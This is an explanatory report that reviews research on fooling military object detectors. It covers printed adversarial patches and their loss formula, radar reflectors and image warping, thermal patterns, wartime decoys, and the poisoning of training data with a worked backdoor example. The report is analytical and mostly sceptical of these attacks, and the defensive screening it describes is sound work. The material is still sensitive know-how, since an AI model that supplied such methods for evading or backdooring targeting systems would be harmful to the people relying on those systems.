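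An adversarial patch needs access only to the scene. It is a printed pattern, optimised against a model, that makes the model miss or misread an object in view. The attacker may use any colours but only inside a small area, which Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, write as

altered image = (1 − M) × original image + M × patch

where M is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The size limit now applies to the patch's area and no longer to how visible it is.

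A person looking at the picture would see both the patch and the vehicle. The attack can still succeed if software screens the video and people look only at the objects it draws boxes around.

Printing makes the attacker's problem harder because one fixed pattern has to work in every frame. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this effect in a simulated city, attacking a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they optimised a separate patch for each of 24 images, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single patch that had to work across many vehicles and heights succeeded on 14 of the same images, and one that also had to be printable succeeded on 10.

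### The patch objective

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, optimised their patches by minimising a sum of three terms, an approach adapted from earlier work on hiding people from surveillance cameras:

patch loss = highest objectness score + a × unprintable colours + b × abrupt colour changes

The numbers a and b set how much the two penalties count.

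Objectness is the detector's score for whether any object is present, so if the highest score in the image falls below the detection threshold, no boxes remain. Lian and colleagues instead use the average score of the detected objects, which draws on more of the detector's output at each step.

The colour penalty exists because a screen can show colours that ink can't reproduce. It adds up each patch pixel's distance from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. The list is usually generic. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that their printer produced colours about 46 percent less vivid than requested. Limiting the patch to those duller colours did not consistently weaken it. The patch became more effective against three of six segmentation models and less effective against two of four detectors.

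The last term penalises the total difference between neighbouring pixels, because distant cameras blur fine detail and a pattern that depends on it would be lost. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of this penalty in simulation. Patches reduced objectness by 33 percent without the penalty and by about 80 percent with a moderate weight. A very heavy weight made the patch almost uniform in colour, and the reduction fell to 47 percent.

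The program pastes the patch into many images, randomly varying its angle, size, brightness and contrast, and looks for the pattern that makes this sum lowest on average. This favours patches that work across a range of angles and lighting.

### Aircraft in simulation, cars outdoors

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to apply patches to detection from the air. The team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. They wanted to hide parked aircraft, which are hard to cover with nets. To try to fool YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family of fast detectors, they digitally pasted patches into about 850 overhead images. For comparison, they also pasted in random patterns of the same size, because covering part of an aircraft makes it harder to detect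 whatever the pattern.

The detector's average precision was 5.6 percent with a patch a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the aircraft's box, and 52.3 percent with a random pattern of that size. With a patch a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box, the figures were 37.8 and 94.0 percent. The smaller patch is stronger evidence for the method, because it covered only 1 percent of the box and a random pattern of that size had little effect. A patch beside the aircraft had much less effect (83.3 percent against 99.0), and so did a less colourful patch. None of the patches was printed.

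Du and colleagues at the University of Adelaide attacked YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they had fine-tuned on overhead pictures of cars. They assumed the attacker knew the detector's internals (a white-box attack). One printed pattern was a sheet for the car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car so that a driver could park between them. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres.

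Woo and Lee later repeated the simulated part of this work, also with YOLOv3. The table below shows the average fall in objectness. The simulation figures are theirs, and the outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues' street test, with the cars parked in the sun.

| | Sheet on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random pattern | 29% | 21% |
| Simulation, optimised pattern | 73% | 85.5% |
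| Outdoors, grey car | 75% | 57% |
| Outdoors, white car | 72% | 25% |

The strips did best in simulation (85.51 percent), but the roof sheet did best outdoors. Woo and Lee plausibly suggest that this is because the roof sheet always keeps its position on the car, while the strips work by changing the car's surroundings and so depend on exact placement.

Woo and Lee present the outdoor results as part of their own evaluation, but their table cites Du and colleagues, whose scores and frame counts are identical. Their 2026 paper therefore adds no new field test, and Shrestha and colleagues wrongly count it as independent evidence of a gap between simulation and reality.

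The outdoor results are also less conclusive than they look. Du and colleagues optimised each patch on pictures of the same street or car park where they later tested it. They did not film cars with random patterns on their roofs, so it is unclear how much of the fall in objectness score came from just covering the roof. In their simulated car park, random patterns alone cut the score by 51 percent. A lower score also doesn't always hide the car. In the real car park, the average fall ranged from 25 percent for one car to 79 percent for another. From a starting score of 0.9, a 25 percent fall would leave 0.67, still above a typical detection threshold of 0.5, while a 79 percent fall would leave 0.19.

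Both teams found that adding simulated snow, rain and fog to the optimisation did not help. In Woo and Lee's simulation, objectness then fell by 79 percent instead of 85.5 with the strips, and by 54 percent instead of 73 with the roof sheet. They suggest that a patch that has to adapt to such varied conditions becomes less effective in any of them. But on their other measure, mean average precision, the weather versions did slightly better in all six comparisons. Precision was 56 percent without patches, 6.0 percent with the ordinary roof sheet and 4.1 percent with the one optimised for weather. Simulated weather seems to help an attacker who wants fewer cars found rather than lower scores on average.

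### Two tests that mostly failed

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* describes a desert test in which RAND Corporation researchers put printed patches 1.2 metres square on a Jeep's roof and on the ground along its route. A drone filmed 22 sequences, mostly from about 120 metres up. The researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The same patches had worked in digital tests. On one set of overhead car pictures, the larger patch cut mean average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size cut it only to 0.27.

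The researchers suspected that size was the problem. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite pictures where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it would have been 48 metres across on the ground. The printed version was about 40 times smaller. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled its effect. The researchers had also optimised only one patch with random changes of size, and none with random changes of angle. The test shows that a patch fails when its scale is badly wrong, but it is weak evidence about whether a patch designed for the right height would work.

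Shrestha and colleagues designed their patches for the right height and still had little success against detectors. They placed 2-metre patches on simulated vehicles, counted how often a detector missed a vehicle it had found before, and subtracted the misses caused by an ordinary printed design of the same size. The largest net effect on a detector was 2.6 percentage points, for YOLOv8n, a small model from 2023. Even for RetinaNet, whose weights they had used to make the patch, the net effect was only 1.9 points. Some segmentation models were far more vulnerable, with a net effect of up to 60 points.

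Their patches had to stay close to a plausible printed design, which left the optimiser much less freedom than Du and colleagues allowed. A garish pattern made for one street would probably do better. Shrestha and colleagues also photographed printed patches on die-cast model cars, and none of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. Even if the true success rate were 13.3 percent, 21 failures in a row would happen 5 percent of the time. The simulated rate was 12.1 percent, so the test was too small to show that printing made the patches worse.

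### Distance, knowledge and the target

A patch works only if the camera records its pattern. In a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, with the camera looking almost straight down, patches fooled one segmentation model 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4 percent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Over that range, the patch's width in the image shrank from roughly 57 pixels to 25. Success also depended on the camera's angle, falling from 29 percent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

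Military drones fly much higher, but they have zoom lenses, so the number of pixels on the target matters more than the height. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide, a poster-sized roof sheet is about 24 pixels long if the frame covers 64 metres of ground. If the frame covers 640 metres, the sheet is only 2 pixels long and its pattern is lost. In a sharp satellite picture, at 30 centimetres per pixel, the sheet would measure 4 pixels by 3. Large objects are easier to protect from satellites because they have room for larger patches. On an aircraft 40 metres long and wide, Adhikari and colleagues' larger patch would be 8 metres across, or about 27 pixels in the same picture. But a plain tarpaulin of that size might work as well.

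Video gives a detector many chances to find an object. At 30 frames a second, if a patch hides a truck in 90 percent of frames, the detector still finds the truck in about three frames every second. A tracker that discards isolated detections might ignore these, but an analyst who saw a box flicker on and off around the truck would have a reason to look more closely.

White-box knowledge is a strong assumption for a secret military model. Du and colleagues defend it as the worst case for the defender, and as realistic when the detector comes from open-source code or the attacker can get a copy. A crashed drone with the model on board could provide one. But the patch might stop working after the model is retrained, which Maven's developers have sometimes done overnight.

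The targets were also easy, because the printed patches were put on civilian cars, a Jeep and toy-sized models, all with fairly smooth, flat surfaces. A rocket launcher has tubes, hatches and mud, and often a net over it. Bright patterns also make a vehicle more conspicuous to people. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found the same trade-off for patterns that cover a vehicle's surface, where unrestricted patterns were highly effective but those a crew could realistically apply were less so. Printed patterns don't change a vehicle's radar echo. There is no confirmed case of a printed patch hiding a vehicle in a war.

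### Do patches work on newer detectors?

Lian and colleagues made patches for ten detectors and tested each patch on all ten, using overhead pictures of aircraft. The table shows average precision for five of the detectors, counting each detector's results on clean pictures as 100 percent. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Detector under attack | Random pattern | Patch made for YOLOv2 | Patch made for this detector |
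|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94% | 6% | 6% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 66% | 59% |
| YOLOv5x | 97% | 78% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 69% | 33% |
| Swin Transformer | 89% | 86% | 74% |

The paper's headline transfer result, a drop of 85.48 percentage points, was against YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO model tested. YOLOv5x, released in 2020, lost only 23 points to a patch made specifically for it. Patches beside the aircraft worked somewhat better against the newer models, but most of those models still kept more than half of their average precision, though YOLOv5n, the smallest version of YOLOv5, fell to 39 percent. Results from YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 therefore probably exaggerate the danger to current systems. Woo and Lee chose YOLOv3 in 2026 partly because it gives an explicit objectness score. YOLOv8 has no separate one, so an attacker would have to suppress its class scores instead.

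Evidence on more recent detectors comes mostly from pictures of pedestrians and traffic. In *AdvSerial* (2026), patches made for one YOLO model often worked on others, with success rates of up to 87 percent. Patches made for YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30 percent of the time against Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and 16 to 62 percent against D-DETR, a transformer, which compares all parts of an image with one another. Patches made for D-DETR fooled YOLO models about 74 percent of the time, but patches made for transformers don't always transfer this well. In Lian and colleagues' aircraft test, the patch made for Swin Transformer was among the weakest against the YOLO models.

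Newer detectors are also vulnerable. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that patches for driving scenes stayed effective against YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer RT-DETR2. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), camouflage patterns for people cut the average precision of various YOLO models by about 37 percent compared with reference patterns. Patches do need to be optimised for detectors, though. Those tested in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) were not, and they took only 3 to 4 points off the mean average precision of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11. For overhead images, the YOLOv8n result of 2.6 points is one of the few with a fair comparison, and it came from a heavily restricted patch.

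An attacker can also design a patch without a similar model. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need the detector's weights and improves the patch using the scores the detector returns. To use it against Maven, an enemy would have to run pictures through Maven's own models and see the results. An enemy without that access couldn't check a patch before relying on it with a drone overhead.

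## Deceiving radar and thermal sensors, and decoys in war

A printed sheet on a truck's roof barely affects synthetic aperture radar (SAR), because radio waves pass through the sheet and bounce off the metal beneath it. An enemy has to change those echoes to deceive the radar.

### Pixels, echoes and pieces of metal

Early research on fooling SAR models used methods developed for photographs, which alter the pixels of a finished image. An attacker on the ground can't change pixels directly. To add a bright spot, they have to place an object that reflects with the right strength in the right place, and one object usually affects a group of pixels. A pattern that no set of objects could produce therefore won't appear in a real image unless the attacker breaks into the radar system itself, which Ye, Kannan and colleagues consider hard (*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image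 Classifiers*, 2023).

Ye and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory, search for objects to add to a vehicle instead of pixels to change. Seven numbers describe each object, including its position, length, orientation and echo strength. A standard physical model predicts how the object would look in the image, and the program adjusts the numbers to raise the classifier's error. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), which used an earlier version of the idea, also started its search in the vehicle's radar shadow. Ye and colleagues allow objects only on the vehicle. Little of the radar's signal reaches the shadow, so a reflector there would hardly show up, and the shadow moves when the radar is on another side of the vehicle.

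To fool target recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images in the field, researchers usually propose corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles that send a radar wave back the way it came. They have also suggested reflective stickers, electronically controlled surfaces and jammers that transmit false echoes. According to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), nobody has physically demonstrated any such attack on SAR recognition.

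Their own simulation does not assume that the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will view the vehicle, an assumption that made earlier attacks look easy. A corner reflector is visible from only about a quarter of all compass directions, so the simulation places several around the vehicle and optimises their positions and tilt over many viewing angles.

| What the attacker knows about the radar's direction | Reflectors | Images misclassified |
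|---|---|---|
| Exact direction | 1 | up to 99.2% |
| Direction to within 45 degrees | 1 | 47.3% |
| Nothing | 3 | 40.7% |
| Nothing | 4 | 69.1% |
| Nothing | 8 | 82.2% |
| Nothing, reflectors placed at random | 4 | 7.4% |

The last row shows that extra bright spots alone rarely confuse the model. The attacker needs to know the model or a similar one. Reflectors optimised against one small neural network for radar images also fooled AlexNet, a different design, in 76.9 percent of images, but attacks built on other models transferred less well. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) tests attacks designed using only simulated images of the vehicles. With three added reflectors, these attacks succeeded in about 26 percent of attempts on average, or 35 percent with a technique that improves transfer.

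The real figures would probably be lower. Lemeire and colleagues leave out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, as well as the vehicle blocking a reflector from view. The program could also put a reflector on a hatch or over a gun sight. If the vehicle moves, the crew may have to remount and realign everything, which is a serious drawback for a rocket launcher that survives by driving away after it fires.

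These attacks also change only the label a system gives the target. Corner reflectors might get a launcher labeled as a truck, but their brightness would make the launcher easier for a SAR system to find in its first pass.

### An attack that bends the background

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warps the radar image instead of adding anything to it. The program divides the image into a three-by-three grid and puts a control point in the middle of each cell. It then shifts the nine points and stretches the image smoothly to follow them. At each step it calculates which shifts would most increase the classifier's error. The central point, which lies over the vehicle, may move only slightly, but the eight points over the surrounding ground may move further because people are less likely to notice distortion there.

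Zhang and colleagues tested SRAW on eight networks trained on MSTAR, a long-standing test collection of ten vehicle types. With full knowledge of each network, the attack made it misclassify an average of 78.6 percent of the images it had classified correctly, with results ranging from 70.6 to 85.9 percent. The best of the eight rival attacks averaged 74.1 percent, so the improvement is modest. Training one network on attacked images cut SRAW's success rate from about 82 to 63 percent. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) compressed SAR models hardened this way for use on small satellites.

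SRAW exists only as a change to image files, so an army couldn't use it to hide a vehicle today. Zhang and colleagues call a physical version "challenging" but suggest that a jammer sending false echoes might one day produce one. The attack still supports an argument about what these networks learn.

A radar image shows only a few bright points of a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues argue that networks designed for photographs have far more capacity than they need to learn these points, and use some of it to learn the surrounding ground. A model can then seem to resist attacks on the vehicle because its answer depends heavily on the background, an effect they call "negative robustness". SRAW's small lead over rival attacks is weak evidence for this, since those attacks alter background pixels too. Experiments that remove the vehicle altogether provide much stronger evidence.

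### How MSTAR rewards learning the grass

Each MSTAR picture shows one vehicle in the middle of flat grassland. The radar pointed down at 17 degrees for the standard training pictures and 15 degrees for the test pictures, and the surroundings hardly changed. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the height, density and moisture of vegetation affect its radar echo. The ground therefore looked slightly different for each type of vehicle, and these differences carried over from the training pictures to the test pictures. A network that learned to identify vehicles by the surrounding grass would score well on the test.

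To measure how much networks rely on the ground, Li and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory. It credits each part of a picture with the average change in the model's score when that part is added to the others. Across eight networks, the ground accounted for between 27 and 50 percent of the total. The largest network relied on the ground most, and only 27 percent of its total came from the vehicle. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast between vehicle and ground across the classes, the networks relied less on the ground, but the large ones still used its texture.

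Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel MSTAR radar picture, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of grass. A modern network trained and tested on these frames named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Another network, which saw only the vehicle and the ground right next to it, scored 98.5 percent. The vehicle therefore contains enough information for a high score, but a network can identify it in most pictures without seeing it. Researchers have warned about this since 2004.

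The newer ATRNet-STAR was supposed to be harder because it covers five scenes, although Shaya notes that its advertised 194,324 pictures include every image twice, in two coordinate systems. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones:

| What the network sees | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
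| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In new scenes, hiding the ground raised accuracy by 8 points, so the ground was misleading the network. Pre-training on radar images didn't solve the problem. SARATR-X, which was pre-trained on about 180,000 of them, scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary network on pictures without vehicles.

An enemy could exploit this without any optimisation, by moving to unfamiliar ground. The network was wrong on 77 percent of pictures in that setting, which is roughly comparable to the simulated effect of four to eight carefully placed reflectors, although the datasets and models differ.

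Gaps in the training pictures also help the enemy. In another of Shaya's tests, the training pictures showed most vehicle types from the test angle but a few only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network mostly mistook those few for the types shown from the test angle. It recognised them 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the training pictures showed no type from the test angle. A military with plenty of pictures of ordinary trucks and few of an enemy's launcher could easily face the same problem.

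### Patterns made of heat

To deceive a thermal camera, an attacker has to change a surface's temperature or how readily it radiates heat. Ordinary ink does little to change either. In 2021 Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University made a thermal detector miss pedestrians who carried a board of small light bulbs, and a year later they did the same with clothing that contained patches of aerogel, an insulating material. A vehicle's temperature changes as its engine warms up and cools down and as the sun heats the metal, so a pattern that stands out from the air at noon may disappear by dusk.

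Thermal images can also hide or exaggerate background differences that an ordinary camera would show. A model trained on hot vehicles against cool night-time sand may learn to rely on that contrast as readily as radar networks learn to rely on the grass around a target. It could then miss a cold vehicle, or one parked among sun-warmed rocks, even if the vehicle had no special pattern on it.

Some weapons rely on thermal images to find their targets. The Storm Shadow cruise missile and a Ukrainian land-attack version of the Neptune reportedly compare the view from an infrared camera with stored pictures as they approach.

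### Tyres, plywood and a cardboard box

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested at the time that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature, but said their effectiveness was unknown.

A year later Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." Moore was describing the effect on models that view aircraft from above, and cited no test or intelligence about Russian intentions, so The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* goes a little too far in treating the remark as official confirmation of Russia's motive. There is no public evidence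 that tyres ever made a missile miss.

Moore's main concern was how quickly the US military could respond. If users can label pictures of tyre-covered planes and retrain the model at once, the trick soon stops working, but if retraining takes six months, the enemy can switch to another trick the next day. Russia has already varied its methods, painting bomber silhouettes on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine, with a fake raised sail, at a naval base.

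Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has, according to The War Zone. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions. The number comes from the side that built the decoys, but the method is plausible because a launcher seen from a drone is often just a small shape, which a copy can match in size and colour. The Czech company Inflatech sells inflatable tanks and launchers that it says also imitate heat and radar signatures.

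A detector that labels an inflatable tank as a tank may be doing what its developers trained it to do. The first Scarlet Dragon exercise relied on this, since its practice target was an inflatable tank. Higher accuracy on images of real tanks wouldn't necessarily help the detector reject a good copy.

The best-known case of people fooling a detector comes from a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) and in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Marines spent six days walking around in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that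 the system detected none of the eight.

The system had learned what walking people look like, so the marines were deliberately causing distribution shift. A human guard would have noticed the box, particularly since the marines inside were giggling. The marines had no access to the model's weights, but they had supplied its training data and could guess what was missing from it, whereas an enemy would know less. This was also a single informal test of an early system, and Scharre cautioned that it didn't represent what AI could do even in 2023.

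### Decoys in the war with Iran

Decoys made it hard for the United States to tell what its strikes on Iran had achieved. In April 2026 the Pentagon said it had struck 11,000 targets in five weeks. But US intelligence agencies believed Iran still had a large share of its missiles and mobile launchers, according to Militarnyi's *US Intelligence*, which relays New York Times reporting. Iran had used so many decoys, and hidden so much equipment in deep caves, that analysts couldn't count its losses. The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours?* (2026) reports that many of the munitions the US thought it had destroyed may have been decoys. The later total of 13,000 targets therefore probably includes an unknown number of decoys.

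It is unclear whether a detector, an analyst or an old target list led US forces to these decoys. Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) says that US strike footage shows attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys, but this is weaker evidence because Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and had a strong motive to mock the campaign.

The JC reported that on 4 March the Israeli military released infrared footage of a strike on what it described as an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Many viewers thought the target was painted on the ground, while others thought the movement of the smoke indicated a real helicopter, according to NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?*. The infrared image alone is not enough to tell, because dark paint in sunlight can become warmer than the concrete around it. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*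 found no official confirmation of a decoy and traced a widely shared picture of painted aircraft to an image generator. That picture persuaded people that Iran had used decoys, which may have helped Iran as much as a real painted decoy would have.

### Optimised patterns, decoys and a second sensor

An attacker needs the target model or a similar one to optimise a pattern or a set of reflectors, and retraining the model may make them ineffective. A decoy builder only needs to know what the real vehicle looks like. The copy can fool an analyst as well as a detector, so a human check offers less protection. Decoys also give their owner feedback, since an enemy missile that hits one shows that it worked. When a vehicle with a printed pattern isn't attacked, its owner learns much less, because no drone may have had it in view.

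Tyres fall somewhere in between. They require no access to a model, but people recognise the bombers underneath without difficulty.

Decoys are especially damaging when real targets are rare. In the earlier example of 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, precision was 31 percent. If the enemy adds 100 decoys and the detector flags 90 of them, precision drops to 19 percent, even though the detector works just as well as before.

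Adding a sensor of another type helps, but how much depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose that a printed pattern cuts a camera model's chance of flagging a launcher to 20 percent, while a radar model still flags it 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the camera model flags a plywood decoy 90 percent of the time and the radar model, which gets little echo from wood, only 10 percent. If the two models make errors independently, the chances of ending up on the target list are:

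| | One sensor is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real launcher under a printed pattern | 92% | 18% |
| Plywood decoy | 91% | 9% |

Accepting a flag from either sensor detects the launcher despite the pattern but also flags the decoy, while requiring both to agree rejects the decoy but misses the launcher. A better rule would send disagreements to an analyst, who could see the vehicle under the pattern and question why a supposed launcher contains no metal. With these numbers, the analyst would have to review about three-quarters of the hidden launchers and four-fifths of the decoys, along with every ordinary disagreement between the models.

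An enemy may need only some sheet metal and a heater to make a decoy work against radar and thermal cameras. Hiding a vehicle from both a camera model and a radar model is much harder, since it would need a printed pattern for the first and a way to suppress or disguise its radar echoes for the second. Adding a second sensor is therefore likely to hinder optimised patterns more than decoys.

General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would fool nobody for long and that a decoy has to mimic a "pattern of life" as well as a signature. A heated plywood launcher doesn't drive, refuel or have a crew as a real one does. Analysts can spot the difference if they watch for long enough, but a real mobile launcher may have moved by then.

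## Tampering with training data and models

Printed patterns, reflectors and decoys are meant to fool a finished detector. An enemy could also interfere earlier, while developers are collecting images and training the model. Corrupting the training data, known as poisoning, can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a chosen trigger sets off.

In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a training set and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained model still recognises ordinary stop signs, but it classifies any stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

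An attacker can also poison training data without using a trigger, for example by mislabelling every rocket launcher as a truck. But a detector that never finds launchers would probably fail its first test. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until the trigger appears.

### A launcher that disappears

In a hypothetical example, a training set contains 10,000 pictures of rocket launchers. An attacker edits 200 of them, adding an orange square to the launcher's roof and deleting the box that a labeller drew around the launcher. The developers then train the detector as usual.

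Finding the launcher lowers the detector's loss on the 9,800 untouched pictures but raises it on the 200 edited ones, where the box is missing. The detector can reduce the loss on both sets by learning to ignore only launchers with orange squares. Unless the attacker also adds some trucks with orange squares and leaves their boxes in place, the detector may learn to ignore anything with a square on it.

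Suppose the finished detector finds 90 percent of ordinary launchers but only 5 percent of marked ones. In a test on 1,000 launchers, recall is 90 percent if none carry the square and 88 percent if 20 do, and few testers would investigate the difference. If the test pictures come from the same poisoned collection, the marked launchers have no boxes, so the test counts each miss as correct.

The crew of a real launcher can then hide it just by putting an orange panel on the roof. The panel doesn't need an optimised pattern, but it must cover enough pixels for the detector to pick it up. The attacker needs access to the training data, but not to the model's weights.

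Researchers have built detectors that behave this way. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe one that finds every zebra in a picture except the one with a patch on it. They made it for TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

### Where tampering could happen

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports that military developers increasingly use public datasets and pre-trained models because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. The images in some large public datasets are hosted across many web domains. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images there, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements.

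An enemy can also influence pictures of its own equipment without access to the training data. If its crews parked every launcher beside an orange panel for several months, labellers would still draw correct boxes, but the detector might come to rely on the panel. It could then miss launchers when the crews took the panels away. This attack is speculative, and it would fail if the developers had enough older pictures. But the marines who beat DARPA's detector with a cardboard box had a similar advantage, since they had supplied its training data.

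Labellers can plant a backdoor without editing any pictures, by choosing a trigger that already appears in some of them. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Routine checks might not catch this. A batch of xView labels could pass with 5 percent of the objects missing, so a worker could leave out one launcher in twenty, always choosing those under a certain kind of net.

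An attacker with access to a model's weights can also plant a backdoor without touching the training data, then offer the model for download under a name that resembles a trusted one. Fine-tuning on clean military images may not remove the backdoor, since early experiments on traffic signs showed that backdoors can survive fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues also describe security researchers who gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models.

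Sharing data means more organisations have to be trustworthy. The NGA's shared store of radar images, for example, includes pictures from several commercial satellite firms. An ally that passes on labelled images also passes on any tampering by its contractors, and the recipient may know little about who labelled them. There appears to be no public example of poisoned images passing between allies.

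Retraining a model overnight, as in Ukraine, gives an attacker new opportunities to tamper with the model and leaves defenders little time for checks. A team that must have a detector working in snow by morning is unlikely to examine every new image. Maven's map software also changed quickly, going through more than 50 rounds of improvements in ten months, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024).

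### How many images an attacker needs

Estimates of how much data an attacker must poison vary widely. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned 1 percent of the training data for a recommendation system based on a language model, and as little as 0.005 percent in other settings. In a collection of 4 million images, about the size of Maven's, those shares would be 40,000 and 200 images.

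Object detectors seem much harder to poison. Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested this on MilCivVeh, a dataset they built from public pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small colourful patch into some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then fine-tuned two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and measured how often the patch made them mistake other vehicles for military trucks.

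The table shows the most successful attack at each level of poisoning. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and here it measures performance on clean images.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 80.1% | 28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 71.5% | 52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | none | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
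| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 69.1% | 49.5% |

This is a poor backdoor. To make the patch work even half the time, the attacker has to corrupt so many training labels that the detector performs visibly worse on ordinary images. In a collection of 4 million images, corrupting the labels on 40 percent would mean changing 1.6 million of them.

Even these success rates probably overstate the patch's effect, because the poisoned detectors often mistook vehicles for trucks at a similar or higher rate without it. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, seem to have caused the errors.

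Their results don't rule out a better attack. The same method had worked in 75.7 percent of attempts on a dataset of everyday photographs, with 30 percent of the training images poisoned. MilCivVeh is also small and mostly shows vehicles from the ground, so it provides little evidence about drone video. Liezenga and colleagues worry more about clean-label attacks, which change pictures subtly and leave the labels correct. These need fewer poisoned images and are harder to spot, but so far researchers have developed them mainly for models that classify whole images.

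### Screening the images

AutoDetect searches training images for patches before anyone trains a model on them. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but makes larger errors on an unusual printed patch.

The program compares each picture with its rebuilt version, pixel by pixel, and averages the error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels. It flags the picture if the largest average error is above a chosen level, such as the 95th percentile of the errors in a small set of clean images. For MilCivVeh, the clean set had 99 images, few enough to check by hand.

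Liezenga and colleagues compared AutoDetect with other methods on test sets in which half the images were poisoned. The scores below give the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a method ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | MilCivVeh | COCO (everyday photographs) | VOC2007 (everyday photographs) |
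|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD, which locates patches | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, made for factory inspection | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |
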